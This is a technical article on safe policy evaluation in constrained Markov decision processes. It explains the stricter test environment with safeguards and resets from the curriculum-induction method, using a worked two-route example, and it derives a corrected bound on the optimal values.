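# Safe policy evaluation in constrained Markov decision processes using a stricter environment

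## Constrained decision problems and the risk of testing an unfinished policy

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. For a car or a drone, no reward makes up for some outcomes, so engineers add constraints. A car might be rewarded for arriving quickly, for example, but required to hit nobody. Safe policy evaluation means measuring how well an agent's current behaviour works without causing the harm that the constraints exist to prevent. This is hardest in the middle of training, when nobody yet knows whether the behaviour is safe. One solution, proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), is to run the unfinished agent in a stricter copy of its environment, where a safeguard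 intervenes before harm occurs, and to use its score there as an estimate of how well it performs.

### States, policies and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An episode lasts at most T steps, where T is called the horizon.

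A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The state includes the step number, because with a finite horizon the best action can depend on how many moves remain. The value of a policy, V_M(π), is the total reward it collects per episode in environment M, averaged over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Episodes here last only a few moves, so there is no need to discount later rewards, as many textbooks do when they let episodes run forever.

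Take an agent that has to get from a start to a goal within T = 3 moves. It has two actions at the start. The long route takes it to the goal, for a reward of 5. The short route takes it to the goal with probability 0.9, for a reward of 6, and with probability 0.1 the agent slips onto a ledge. From the ledge it can only fall, on its next move, into an unsafe final state with no reward. Reaching the goal or the unsafe state ends the episode. This is the two-route example, and its values are quick to work out:

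- always long: V_M = 5, with probability 0 of a fall;
- always short: V_M = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, with probability 0.1 of a fall.

An agent that cares only about reward will take the short route every time and fall once in ten episodes.

### Adding the constraint

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a limit on some expected cost. The cost can be anything that adds up over an episode, such as energy used or hard braking. Here it is visits to a set D of unsafe states, and the problem becomes:

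maximise V_M(π), subject to (expected number of visits to D per episode) ≤ κ.

The number κ is the tolerance. Turchetta and colleagues use the same form, apart from the indexing of the last step. Entering D ends the episode, so an episode can contain at most one visit, and the expected number of visits equals the probability of a violation. The two can differ when an agent can enter unsafe states repeatedly, but the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of visits (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A limit on the expected number of visits therefore also caps the probability.

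A limit of this kind applies to an average. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) warn in *DOPE* that it gives no guarantee for any single run, and that even a small fraction of time in a bad state might be unacceptable in, for example, a power system. Wachi and colleagues list stricter formulations, in which the limit must hold with probability one or at every step. This problem disappears when κ = 0, because a count that cannot be negative averages zero only if it is zero with probability one.

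A policy that keeps within the limits is feasible. In the two-route example "always long" is feasible whatever the tolerance, while "always short" is feasible only if κ is at least 0.1. Suppose κ = 0.05. Of the two policies that never randomise, only the long route survives, with a value of 5. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start does better:

| Policy at the start | Value in M | Probability of a fall | Feasible at κ = 0.05? |
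|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Half long, half short | 5.2 | 0.05 | yes |
| Always short | 5.4 | 0.1 | no |

The coin toss uses exactly the allowed tolerance, and no feasible policy has a higher value. A different κ would require a differently weighted coin and give a different optimum. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs with the general result and ties the need for randomness to problems with several constraints, but the table shows that a single constraint can make randomness necessary.

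Backward induction, the usual way of solving decision problems, fails under such a constraint. Without the constraint, one can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state, and get a policy with no randomness. With it, whether a risky action is acceptable in one state depends on how much of the tolerance the policy uses in other states, including ones the agent might have reached instead, so the action in each state can't be chosen separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give this as the reason for using linear programming.

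### Visit counts and the linear programme

We can solve for expected visit counts instead of action probabilities. Let q_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t of an episode. This is also the expected number of times that this happens at step t, since it can happen at most once. The table of all these values is the policy's occupancy measure.

Expected reward is then a weighted sum: each visit count times the reward that goes with it. So is the expected number of violations, with each visit count multiplied by the chance that the action leads straight into D. Write r(s, a) for the average reward of taking a in s, and P(D | s, a) for that chance. Adapted to episodes that can end early, the programme in Efroni and colleagues reads:

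- maximise the sum of q_t(s, a) · r(s, a) over all steps, non-final states and actions;
- keep the sum of q_t(s, a) · P(D | s, a) at or below κ;
- at step 0, make the counts for each state add up to the probability of starting there;
- at every later step, make the counts for each state add up to the flow into it, which is the sum of P(s | s′, a′) · q_{t−1}(s′, a′) over the previous states and actions;
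- let no count be negative.

Every line is linear in q, so standard software can solve the problem. Dividing each count by the total for its state recovers the policy, in which the probability of a in s at step t is q_t(s, a) / Σ_b q_t(s, b).

This becomes much simpler in the two-route example. Let x be the count for "short" at the start and y the count for "long", so x + y = 1. The count for the ledge one step later is 0.1x, and since a fall from the ledge is certain, the constraint is 0.1x ≤ κ. The objective is 5y + 5.4x. At κ = 0.05, the best choice is the same coin toss as before, x = y = 0.5.

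Linear constraints also make the set of feasible visit counts convex. If the visit counts of two feasible policies are averaged, the result belongs to another feasible policy, whose value is the average of their values. One way to produce the averaged counts is to toss a coin before each episode and follow the chosen policy throughout. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state generally does not produce the same counts, because one policy may reach a given state far more often than the other.

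### Why training needs the values of unfinished policies

All of this assumes known transition probabilities, from which V_M(π) could be calculated without testing the policy. A learning agent does not have them. It repeatedly revises its policy from experience, producing a series of intermediate policies, and whoever runs the training needs rough estimates of their values.

The last policy produced in training is often not the best. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds each. They estimated the true value of every policy produced along the way from 500 starting states. Performance rose, fell and recovered, and the usual ways of choosing a policy could select one much worse than the best. Some software libraries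 return the last policy. Others return the one that looked best on training data, but those data can mix episodes from several successive policies. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend using separate validation episodes, within a computing budget. The checkpoint procedure in *For SALE* (2023) is similar but needs no separate episodes. It assesses the current policy over a few episodes that also serve as training data, and replaces the stored policy only if the current one performs better. It compares worst episodes rather than averages, so an assessment can stop as soon as one episode scores below the stored policy's worst.

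Deciding when to stop training also requires values for the intermediate policies. Echevarrieta and colleagues measure how much of the training had passed when a policy as good as the selected one first appeared. If that figure is 70 per cent, the last 30 per cent of training did not improve the result.

A policy's values also guide training in stages. In the experiments of Turchetta and colleagues, the agent moves to the next stage once its unfinished policy has a high enough average return and a low enough rate of violations.

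The obvious way to get such figures is to run the policy in M and average the results. Testing a bad policy in a simulator wastes only computing time, but testing it on a physical machine can cause harm. Turchetta and colleagues do not evaluate intermediate policies in M because those policies may not be safe there.

The two-route example shows how many falls testing can involve. Suppose the current policy is "always short" and the tester, who does not know the odds, wants to establish that it beats the long route's return of 5. Each episode returns 6 or 0, with a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Separating 5.4 from 5 by two standard errors takes 81 episodes, with about eight falls on average. The chance of no falls is about 1 in 5,000. If κ is 0.05, the tester has also run every episode at twice the permitted risk, and could only have discovered this from the falls.

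### Safe at the end, safe while learning, safe while testing

"Safe" can describe three different things here, and a method may deliver one without the others.

The most common guarantee is safety of the final policy, which means that the policy the agent ends up with is feasible in M. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, object that most work on CMDPs guarantees either this, and only once learning has converged, or zero violation only in expectation. Neither guarantee helps much in their example of a rover on Mars learning which terrain it can cross, because a single mistake can damage the rover.

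For learning to be safe, every policy the agent uses along the way must stay within the limits, not just the final one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tolerates poor reward while the agent learns but requires the cost limit to hold in every episode. This is difficult because the agent must act to learn the transition probabilities, yet it needs those probabilities to determine which policies are feasible. Bura and colleagues therefore assume that the agent starts with a known safe policy, however mediocre, and Wendl and colleagues assume that it has a cautious policy to fall back on. Under these assumptions, both prove that the limit holds throughout learning with high probability.

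Agents that end up similarly safe can differ greatly in how often they fail during training. Turchetta and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with and without automatic safeguards. The unprotected agents failed about 1,229 times each during training, compared with 1.6 times for agents under the best sequence of safeguards. Yet the unprotected agents looked slightly safer in final tests, failing 7.9 per cent of them, compared with 10.5 per cent for the protected agents.

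Some papers compromise by allowing violations during learning as long as their total grows slowly. Efroni and colleagues distinguish a total that counts only the excess over the limit from one that lets episodes under the limit offset those over it. With κ = 0.05, an agent that alternates between the two routes is 0.05 over the limit when it takes the short route and 0.05 under it when it takes the long one. The total with offsets stays near zero, even though the agent falls about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, while the total that counts only the excess grows by 0.05 every two episodes.

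Safety during testing concerns the runs used to estimate a policy's value. It is easy to overlook because an agent can learn harmlessly, from old records or under supervision, and then cause damage in the validation episodes. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, treat it as a separate problem. They want to estimate the value of one policy but may collect data with a different one, which must satisfy a safety constraint. They show that for some decision problems no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even with full knowledge of the problem's parameters. The two-route example suggests why, since a tester who may only take the long route learns nothing about how often slips happen on the short one.

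A method that is safe during learning does not automatically show how the unfinished policy would perform by itself. The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues switches to a cautious fallback policy whenever the predicted cost of continuing would exceed the budget. This protects the agent, but the episode's return then comes from both policies together, and may be higher or lower than the unfinished policy would have earned alone. A test environment with a built-in safeguard has the same problem.

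## Building the stricter test environment

A test environment can be made stricter than the original in two ways, only one of which gives any protection during the test. The weaker way is to lower the cost limit κ, say from 0.05 to 0.01, and leave the transitions unchanged. In the two-route example, the best feasible policy then takes the short route one time in ten instead of one time in two. But the limit doesn't change what happens while a policy runs. An agent that always takes the short route falls in one episode out of ten, whether κ is 0.05, 0.01 or zero. A tester could refuse to run such a policy only if they already knew its expected cost, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

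In the stronger sense, a safeguard changes what happens by moving the agent out of danger. CISR, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, combines both senses. Its test environment M_0 has a safeguard and a limit on how often a policy may need it. The safeguard makes the test safe, and the limit is only for judging the policy.

### From M to M_0

The construction starts from a copy of M, with the same states, the same actions and the same set D of unsafe states. The designer then makes five changes:

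1. Choose a trigger set D_0, the states in which the safeguard takes over.
2. For each trigger state s, choose a reset distribution T_0(s′ | s), the probability that the safeguard puts the agent in state s′. Every such s′ must lie outside D_0.
3. Alter the transitions in trigger states only. Outside D_0, P_0(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a). Inside D_0, P_0(s′ | s, a) = T_0(s′ | s), whatever action the agent picks.
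4. Set the reward to zero on the reset step, when the agent goes from a trigger state to a state outside D_0. All other rewards stay the same.
5. Set two tolerances: κ_0 for the expected number of visits to D per episode, and τ_0 for the expected number of visits to D_0.

A policy is feasible in M_0 if it stays within both tolerances. M and M_0 behave identically until an episode reaches its first trigger state, so a policy that never reaches one has the same value in both.

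A reset costs the agent nothing except the step it takes. An agent could therefore learn to rely on the safeguard, and τ_0 is there to count this against it. Turchetta and colleagues used different tolerances for different resets in Frozen Lake, a simulated grid of slippery ice that the agent must cross without falling into a lake. Their soft reset returned the agent to where it had been one step before, with a tolerance of 0.1. Their hard reset sent it back to the start, with a tolerance of zero. (Strictly speaking, T_0 depends only on the current state, so a soft reset of this kind needs a state that also records the previous position.)

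The safeguard may do things that the agent can't. The paper compares this to a parent setting a child's bicycle upright when the child can't. But the reset must be physically possible in M, because a rescue that no controller could carry out would offer no protection outside a simulator. The agent does not need to know where the trigger states are.

Other designs end the episode instead of resetting the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), a backup policy steers the machine to safety. Instead of data from the rescue, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −1, followed by a state that the agent never leaves. In CISR the episode continues, so a policy's return can include reward earned after a rescue.

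### Why no policy can do harm in M_0

A safeguard in the wrong place is useless, since the agent can fall before it acts. Proposition 2 of Turchetta and colleagues gives two conditions that rule this out:

- every unsafe state is also a trigger state, so D ⊆ D_0;
- no action leads straight from a state outside D_0 into D, so P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every s outside D_0, every action a and every s′ in D.

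If both hold and no episode starts in an unsafe state, then no policy ever reaches an unsafe state in M_0.

The proof is by induction on the steps of an episode. Suppose the agent is in a safe state s. If s lies outside D_0, the transitions are those of M, and M has no direct transition from s into D. If s is a trigger state, the safeguard moves the agent to a state outside D_0, which is safe because D lies inside D_0. The next state is therefore safe in both cases, so an episode that starts in a safe state stays safe until it ends. No policy can change how often episodes start in an unsafe state, so if M has any feasible policy, κ must already allow for those episodes.

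The proof uses no property of the policy, so the proposition also holds for an untrained agent, a half-trained one, or one that is trying to fall, although it is worded for "an optimal student". This is essential for testing, because the tester does not know what kind of policy is being run. Since no policy visits D, κ_0 can be set to zero without excluding any policy, and only τ_0 distinguishes feasible policies from infeasible ones.

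The smallest trigger set that satisfies both conditions consists of D plus every state from which some action could lead directly into D with any nonzero probability, however small. A larger set also works, as long as some state remains outside it where the agent can be placed.

An independent re-implementation by Sextro and Loos, *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, gives some practical support. They trained agents on Frozen Lake and on a larger map, with several kinds of reset. Agents with a safeguard never failed during training, while agents without one failed about 3,670 times each on Frozen Lake and 2,450 times each on the larger map.

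### The estimate in the two-route example

Turchetta and colleagues define the estimated value of any policy as its value in the test environment:

V̂(π) = V_{M_0}(π).

The tester estimates π's expected return in M_0 by running the policy for a number of episodes and averaging the returns. The tester can also measure how often it needs the safeguard in these episodes and compare this with τ_0.

In the two-route example, the only unsafe state is the one at the bottom of the fall. The agent can reach it in one move from the ledge but not from the start, so the smallest trigger set contains the ledge and the unsafe state itself. Let the safeguard put the agent back at the start. That is both one step back and the beginning of the episode, so soft and hard resets are the same here. Each route takes one move. An agent that slips on its first move loses the second to the reset and has the third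 left for another attempt. If it follows the same rule again, the results are:

| Policy | Value in M | Value in M_0 | Falls per episode in M | Visits to the ledge per episode in M_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always short | 5.4 | 5.94 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The value of 5.94 is 0.9 × 6 from the first attempt plus 0.1 × 0.9 × 6 from the second. The expected number of visits to the ledge is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1. One episode in a hundred ends with the agent on the ledge and no moves left. The model doesn't cover what happens next, but on a real ledge the safeguard would still have to fetch the agent.

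Testing "always short" for 81 episodes in M caused about eight falls. In M_0, the same number of episodes causes about nine visits to the ledge and no falls. If τ_0 is 0.05, the tester also learns by counting resets that the policy is infeasible in M_0. However, the estimated value is 0.54 too high, because a rescued agent gets a second attempt that it would not get in M.

### The estimate in the training loop

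In CISR, a second program, called the teacher, uses these estimates to decide how the agent trains. Each stage of training has its own safeguard, and therefore its own altered version of M. After each stage, the teacher tests the current policy and chooses the next environment based on the policy's estimated value and how often it triggered the safeguard. The agent keeps what it has learned from one stage to the next. On Frozen Lake, the teacher could make this choice every 10,000 steps, and each agent trained for 11 such periods.

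The teacher also learns. After an agent finishes, the estimated value of its final policy is the score for the whole sequence of stages, and the teacher tries a better sequence on a new agent. This score can be divided among the stages by crediting stage n with V̂(π_n) − V̂(π_{n−1}), the progress made during that stage. These differences and the value of the initial policy add up to the final estimate. The teacher receives a large penalty if a policy breaks the limits of M_0.

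M_0 can also serve as a training stage, or it can be used only for tests. Turchetta and colleagues did not use a separate M_0 in their experiments. The teacher tested each intermediate policy in the environment where the agent had just been training. It measured the final policy's return directly in M because training was over. Testing in M was harmless in a simulator, but a final policy can still be unsafe, as the failures in the final Lunar Lander tests showed. The experiments are therefore better evidence for training with safeguards than for the estimator as the paper defines it.

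### What the designer and the teacher must know

Turchetta and colleagues write that the teacher doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics or the agent's reward. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one of the four reviewers doubted both claims. The reviewer questioned how anyone could find a trigger set that covers all the ways into D without knowing the dynamics, and how the teacher could measure a policy's value without knowing the reward.

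In the paper, the teacher is given the trigger sets and resets, so it doesn't need to know the dynamics to design them. Designing them may require approximate knowledge of the dynamics near dangerous states, which the paper considers far less demanding than perfect knowledge of the whole environment. That is a weaker requirement, but the designer must now meet it instead of the teacher.

The size of that burden depends on the problem. It is light on Frozen Lake because the agent moves at most one tile per step, so only the tiles next to a lake can lead into it. Turchetta and colleagues used trigger sets that reach one or two tiles out from the lakes. The designer does not need to know that the ice sends the agent sideways on 20 per cent of its moves. It is harder to draw a boundary when states are continuous or the agent sees only camera images. Sextro and Loos found it easier to define safe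 resets than suitable trigger states, and they expect difficulties where the state space is complex, changing or only partly visible. A wide margin is not always an option, because on Sextro and Loos's larger map a trigger set that reached two tiles out from the danger could stop the agent from solving the task.

The safeguard also has to recognise a trigger state in time, and it can have better sensors than the agent to do so. In one experiment, Turchetta and colleagues gave the agents noisy readings of their position but gave the safeguard exact ones. A laboratory might similarly use motion-capture cameras that will not be there later.

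A different reviewer objected that the paper assumes every safeguard meets the conditions of Proposition 2 without discussing whether this is feasible. The published version calls the assumption a conceptual simplification and cites aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance, which it says guarantee near-absolute safety. Both are good examples of safeguards that work, but engineers understand the dynamics near the danger very well in these cases, so the examples give little guidance for systems where nobody does.

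A reviewer raised a point about the reward, and Turchetta and colleagues replied that the teacher can judge progress by its own measure of performance, which may differ from the agent's. The reviewer accepted this but noted that their experiments still rely on the teacher knowing the agent's expected return.

I would separate two kinds of knowledge here.

 

The teacher needs the rewards that the agent receives during the test, because they define V_{M_0}(π), but it does not need the formula for the reward. If it scores policies by a different measure, it may rank them differently. Suppose it uses the fraction of episodes that reach the goal. In M_0 the long route then scores 1 and the short route 0.99, so the teacher prefers the long route, although the short route earns more reward in both environments.

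### When the conditions hold only roughly

Turchetta and colleagues could not satisfy Proposition 2 exactly on Lunar Lander because the ground, apart from a flat landing pad, has a different shape in every episode, and the agent observes its coordinates but not its distance from the ground. They instead defined a funnel above the pad. The safeguard acts if the lander drops below a sloping line on either side of the pad, or if it moves too fast or tilts too far for its height while directly above the pad. It then stops the lander, levels it and moves it to a safer position.

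During 1.5 million steps of training with a single safeguard, agents failed an average of 1.0 times with a narrow funnel and 3.4 times with a wide one, compared with more than a thousand times with no safeguard. Even a roughly drawn trigger set prevented almost all the failures, though even one failure would be unacceptable with a real spacecraft.

An imperfect trigger set still allows some violations in M_0, but their probability can be bounded. Suppose that, from any state outside D_0, every action has at most a δ chance of leading straight into D, and that resets always work. An episode has at most T steps, so the chance of a violation in M_0 is at most Tδ. For example, suppose the short route has a 1 per cent chance of a direct fall that bypasses the ledge, on top of the 10 per cent chance of a slip. In M, "always short" then falls in 11 per cent of episodes, or about nine times in 81.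 In M_0, it falls in 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.1 per cent of episodes, or just under once in 81.

Real rescues can also fail or take several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) handles this by checking whether a backup policy could, with high probability, return the agent to a region where that policy can keep it safe. The guarantee has the same additive form as the bound above. If the risks allowed at each step sum to ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

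Wagener and colleagues derive a bound for safeguards that rely on estimated risks. Their rule compares the estimated risk of taking the agent's proposed action and then following a backup policy with the estimated risk of following the backup policy immediately. If the first is higher by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. If the estimates may understate the risk by up to σ from one step to the next, the remaining risk is at most the backup policy's own estimated risk plus (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The term 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon, so errors that hardly matter in a three-move episode can be serious in a long one. With γ = 0.99, a combined σ + η of only 0.001 can add 0.1 to the probability of harm.

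### Computing trigger sets

Research on shields, mechanisms that block an agent's unsafe actions, offers ways to calculate where the danger begins. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute for each state s the lowest probability β(s), over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

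β(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

One can solve the equation by starting with 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then applying it repeatedly. The values approach β from below, so stopping early understates the risk. The 2025 paper therefore uses a variant that yields an upper bound. In the two-route example, β is 1 on the ledge, which the designer doesn't have to identify beforehand, and 0 at the start, where the long route avoids all risk.

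However, a trigger set made of the states with high β may not satisfy Proposition 2, because β is calculated for an agent that acts as safely as possible from then on. A tile beside a cliff can have β = 0 because the agent could walk away, yet an unfinished policy might walk off the edge. If a safeguard responds to states, its trigger set must include every state where even the worst action could lead to D, meaning max_a P(D | s, a) > 0.

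Shields avoid this problem by evaluating actions. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to compute the risk of every action in every state, and prevents the agent from choosing actions that are too risky. On a slippery grid with lava, the risk threshold, 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. Turchetta and colleagues drew the same kind of margin by hand.

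But blocking actions can change the policy under test. Every action on the ledge ends in a fall, so a shield with no outside help has to act at the start. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows any mixture of actions that stays within a risk budget. With a budget of 0.05, the agent may take the short route with a probability of at most 0.5. Taking it with a probability of exactly 0.5 is the best feasible policy from the linear programme, so the shield is well suited to training. It is a poor way to test "always short" because it never runs that policy unchanged, and the mixture it runs instead still falls in one episode out of twenty.

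Allowing some risk also makes shields harder to design. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) contains a proof that no shield of the kind it covers can guarantee a limit on risk and still allow every safe policy. Two risky actions in different states may be acceptable separately but not together. The shield then has to block one of them, which interferes with a safe policy that uses it. Classical shields, which keep unsafe states out of reach, can allow every action that leads to safe states.

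All these calculations require the transition probabilities, or at least those that matter for safety, so they answer the reviewer's objection only if those probabilities can be estimated from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. They put a confidence interval around every transition probability and built shields for the worst case within those intervals. These shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from point estimates often missed it when the sample size was small or moderate. With too little data, however, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

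Proposition 2 requires showing that a transition is impossible, which data alone can never do. Even after a thousand moves without a fall, a fall could still have a very small probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for any transition that can happen. If that minimum is 0.01, and an action leads to the same next state 368 times out of 368, their 95 per cent interval is narrow enough to rule out any other next state.

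Someone still has to try those actions near the danger, and the 2026 experiments used a simulator for this. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead assumes a small initial region in which the agent is known to be safe. The method computes a candidate for a larger region from data, and the shield uses it only after it passes a separate certification step. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield changes continuously as the agent gathers experience. The agent must then explore beyond the actions the shield currently allows, so safety and learning conflict again.

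## How the optimal values of the two problems compare

When a tester runs "always short" in M_0, the estimate comes out at 5.94, although the policy is worth only 5.4 in M. Turchetta and colleagues expect the opposite kind of error, at least once the agent has learned as well as it can. Let π* be the best feasible policy in M, and π̂* the best feasible policy in M_0. They state that

V_{M_0}(π̂*) ≤ V_M(π*).

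If this inequality is right, the best score an agent can earn in the test environment is no higher than the best score it can earn in the original environment. Turchetta and colleagues justify the inequality briefly, by saying that M_0 has more constraints than M. Their appendix proves Propositions 1 and 2, but not this inequality.

Extra constraints can only lower the best achievable value if nothing else changes, because the maximum over a smaller set of policies can't exceed the maximum over a larger one. But M_0 also has different transitions and different rewards, so the same policy can be worth different amounts in the two environments. The inequality follows if two things are true:

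- every policy that is feasible in M_0 is also feasible in M;
- such a policy earns no more in M_0 than it does in M.

If π̂* earns no more reward in M_0 than in M, then V_{M_0}(π̂*) ≤ V_M(π̂*). If π̂* is also feasible in M, then V_M(π̂*) ≤ V_M(π*), because π* is the best feasible policy in M. Turchetta and colleagues prove that policies feasible in M_0 are also feasible in M, under a simple condition on the tolerances. There is no such proof for the assumption about reward, which can be false.

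### Why feasibility carries over

By Proposition 1, if κ_0 + τ_0 ≤ κ, every policy feasible in M_0 is also feasible in M. Without the safeguard, an agent can fall after entering a trigger state, where the safeguard would have rescued it in M_0, or it can fall without entering one, in which case it would have fallen in M_0 too. The condition keeps the sum of the tolerances for these two kinds of failure at or below κ.

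To prove it, take any policy π and split each episode at its first trigger state. M and M_0 have the same transitions up to that point, so they produce the same partial episodes with the same probabilities. In particular, the probability p that an episode contains a trigger state at all is the same in both. The violations in M then come from two groups of episodes:

- Episodes with a trigger state. Each of these contains at most one violation, because entering D ends the episode, so together they contribute at most p. And p is at most the expected number of trigger visits in M_0, because each of these episodes contains at least one.
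- Episodes without a trigger state. These are identical in M and M_0, so they contribute the same expected number of violations in both, which is at most the total for M_0.

Adding the two gives

E_M[visits to D] ≤ E_{M_0}[visits to D_0] + E_{M_0}[visits to D].

If π is feasible in M_0, the right-hand side is at most τ_0 + κ_0, which is at most κ, so π is feasible in M.

The inequality between expected counts holds for every policy, including one that breaks every limit. This makes it more useful to a tester than the proposition, because the tester can count rescues without causing harm and use the count as an upper limit on the rate of falls in M. "Always short" makes 0.11 trigger visits per episode in M_0 and never falls there, so it can fall in at most 11 per cent of episodes in M. The true figure is 10 per cent, which the tester can get exactly by counting episodes that contain a trigger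 instead of counting trigger visits, since the proof uses only p.

The limit is this tight only because everyone who reaches the ledge falls. On Frozen Lake, the tiles beside the lakes are trigger states, but most steps onto them would not end in the water. If an agent steps on one in every episode, the upper limit on its chance of falling in is 100 per cent, however small the actual chance would be.

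The tolerance κ_0 matters only when D_0 does not contain all of D. If it does, every episode that reaches D also counts as a trigger, so τ_0 ≤ κ is enough. One reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues doubted the proposition as submitted, because an agent could enter D while avoiding D_0 if D_0 did not cover D. Another noticed that the supplement already contained a correction. The published condition addresses the problem by counting such entries into D against κ_0.

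The reviewer who raised the doubt also asked about unsafe states that do not end the episode. The proof fails in that case because it assumes at most one violation per episode. If up to K violations can follow the first trigger, the same argument works provided that Kτ_0 + κ_0 ≤ κ. For a delivery van that might brake dangerously ten times on a trip, the tester would have to make τ_0 ten times smaller.

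### Why the best value can be higher in M_0

The counterexample and the corrected bound below are new and do not come from Turchetta and colleagues.

In the two-route example, the tolerances κ = τ_0 = 0.12 and κ_0 = 0 satisfy the condition of Proposition 1. As before, the safeguard moves the agent from the ledge to the start, which leaves time for one more attempt. "Always short" makes 0.11 trigger visits per episode, so it is feasible in M_0, where it is worth 5.94. It is also feasible in M, where it falls in 10 per cent of episodes. But in M it is worth 5.4, and no policy there is worth more, even without the constraint. So the best value in M_0 is 0.54 higher than the best possible value in M.

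The extra 0.54 comes from the second attempt after a rescue. The tolerance τ_0 limits how often rescues happen, but not how much value each one adds. The teacher's large penalty for breaking the limits of M_0 doesn't help either, because "always short" doesn't break them.

The claim does hold when τ_0 = 0 and κ_0 ≤ κ. A policy whose expected number of triggers is zero has zero probability of triggering the safeguard, so it has the same value in both environments, and the argument from extra constraints is then correct. In the example, setting τ_0 to zero leaves only the long route feasible in M_0, and its value of 5 is below the optimum of 5.4 in M.

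Turchetta and colleagues saw the same mechanism during training. On Frozen Lake, agents trained with only one of the two soft resets reached the goal in 85 and 83 per cent of episodes in M, and then stopped improving. They attribute this to the soft reset letting the agent recover from mistakes in a way that the original environment does not. The result doesn't test the inequality directly, because they did not compare the same policies' values with and without the safeguard.

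Agents that trained only with the hard reset, which had zero tolerance, never reached the goal. Their average return was −0.22, all of it from the penalty of 0.01 per step. Agents trained with the best sequence of stages, which began with a soft reset and switched to the hard one, succeeded in 96 per cent of episodes. So zero tolerance makes the inequality hold but is a poor choice for early training.

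### A corrected bound

When τ_0 is positive, the inequality needs an extra term for the reward that follows a rescue. Let B be the most a rescue can add to later reward. For each trigger state and step, this difference is the highest expected reward any policy could still collect in M_0 minus the lowest any policy could still collect in M. B is the largest of these differences, or zero if they are all negative. It includes any gain from later rescues.

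Now take a policy π that is feasible in M_0, and split its episodes at the first trigger state once more. Rewards before the first trigger are the same in both environments, and so are entire episodes without one. Only the episodes with a trigger can differ, and these have probability p. On average, they return at most B more in M_0 than in M. Therefore

V_{M_0}(π) ≤ V_M(π) + pB ≤ V_M(π) + τ_0·B.

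If κ_0 + τ_0 ≤ κ, then π is also feasible in M, so V_M(π) is at most V_M(π*). Since this holds for every feasible policy in M_0, including the best one,

V_{M_0}(π̂*) ≤ V_M(π*) + τ_0·B.

In the two-route example, an agent that slips on its first move has one move left after the reset. That move is worth at most 5.4, while in M the agent falls and earns nothing, so B = 5.4. The optimal values for several tolerances are:

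| κ = τ_0 | Best value in M | Best value in M_0 | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 5.45 | 5.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.4 | 5.90 | 5.94 |
| 0.12 | 5.4 | 5.94 | 6.05 |

The original inequality fails in every row except the top one, so making τ_0 small does not make it hold. At 0.05, the best policy in M_0 chooses its first move by a fair coin toss and, after a rescue, takes the long route. It uses its whole allowance of triggers on the first attempt because the long route gives nearly the same reward on the second attempt without using any. In M, the same policy is just the coin toss, and its value is 5.2.

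The corrected bound is close to the true optimum here, but a designer will seldom know B exactly. If no reward is negative and no episode can return more than G, then B is at most G. In this example G = 6, so with τ_0 = 0.01 the best value in M_0 can exceed the best value in M by at most 0.06, which most testers could accept.

The bound is weaker with a tolerance of 0.1, as in the soft resets on Frozen Lake. The goal is worth 6 there as well, so the bound allows an excess of roughly 0.6. The best sequence of stages achieved an average return of 5.37 in M, compared with 4.84 for the better of the two soft resets used alone. An error of 0.6 could hide that difference. Longer tasks with repeated rewards make B larger still, because an agent rescued early has more time to collect rewards.

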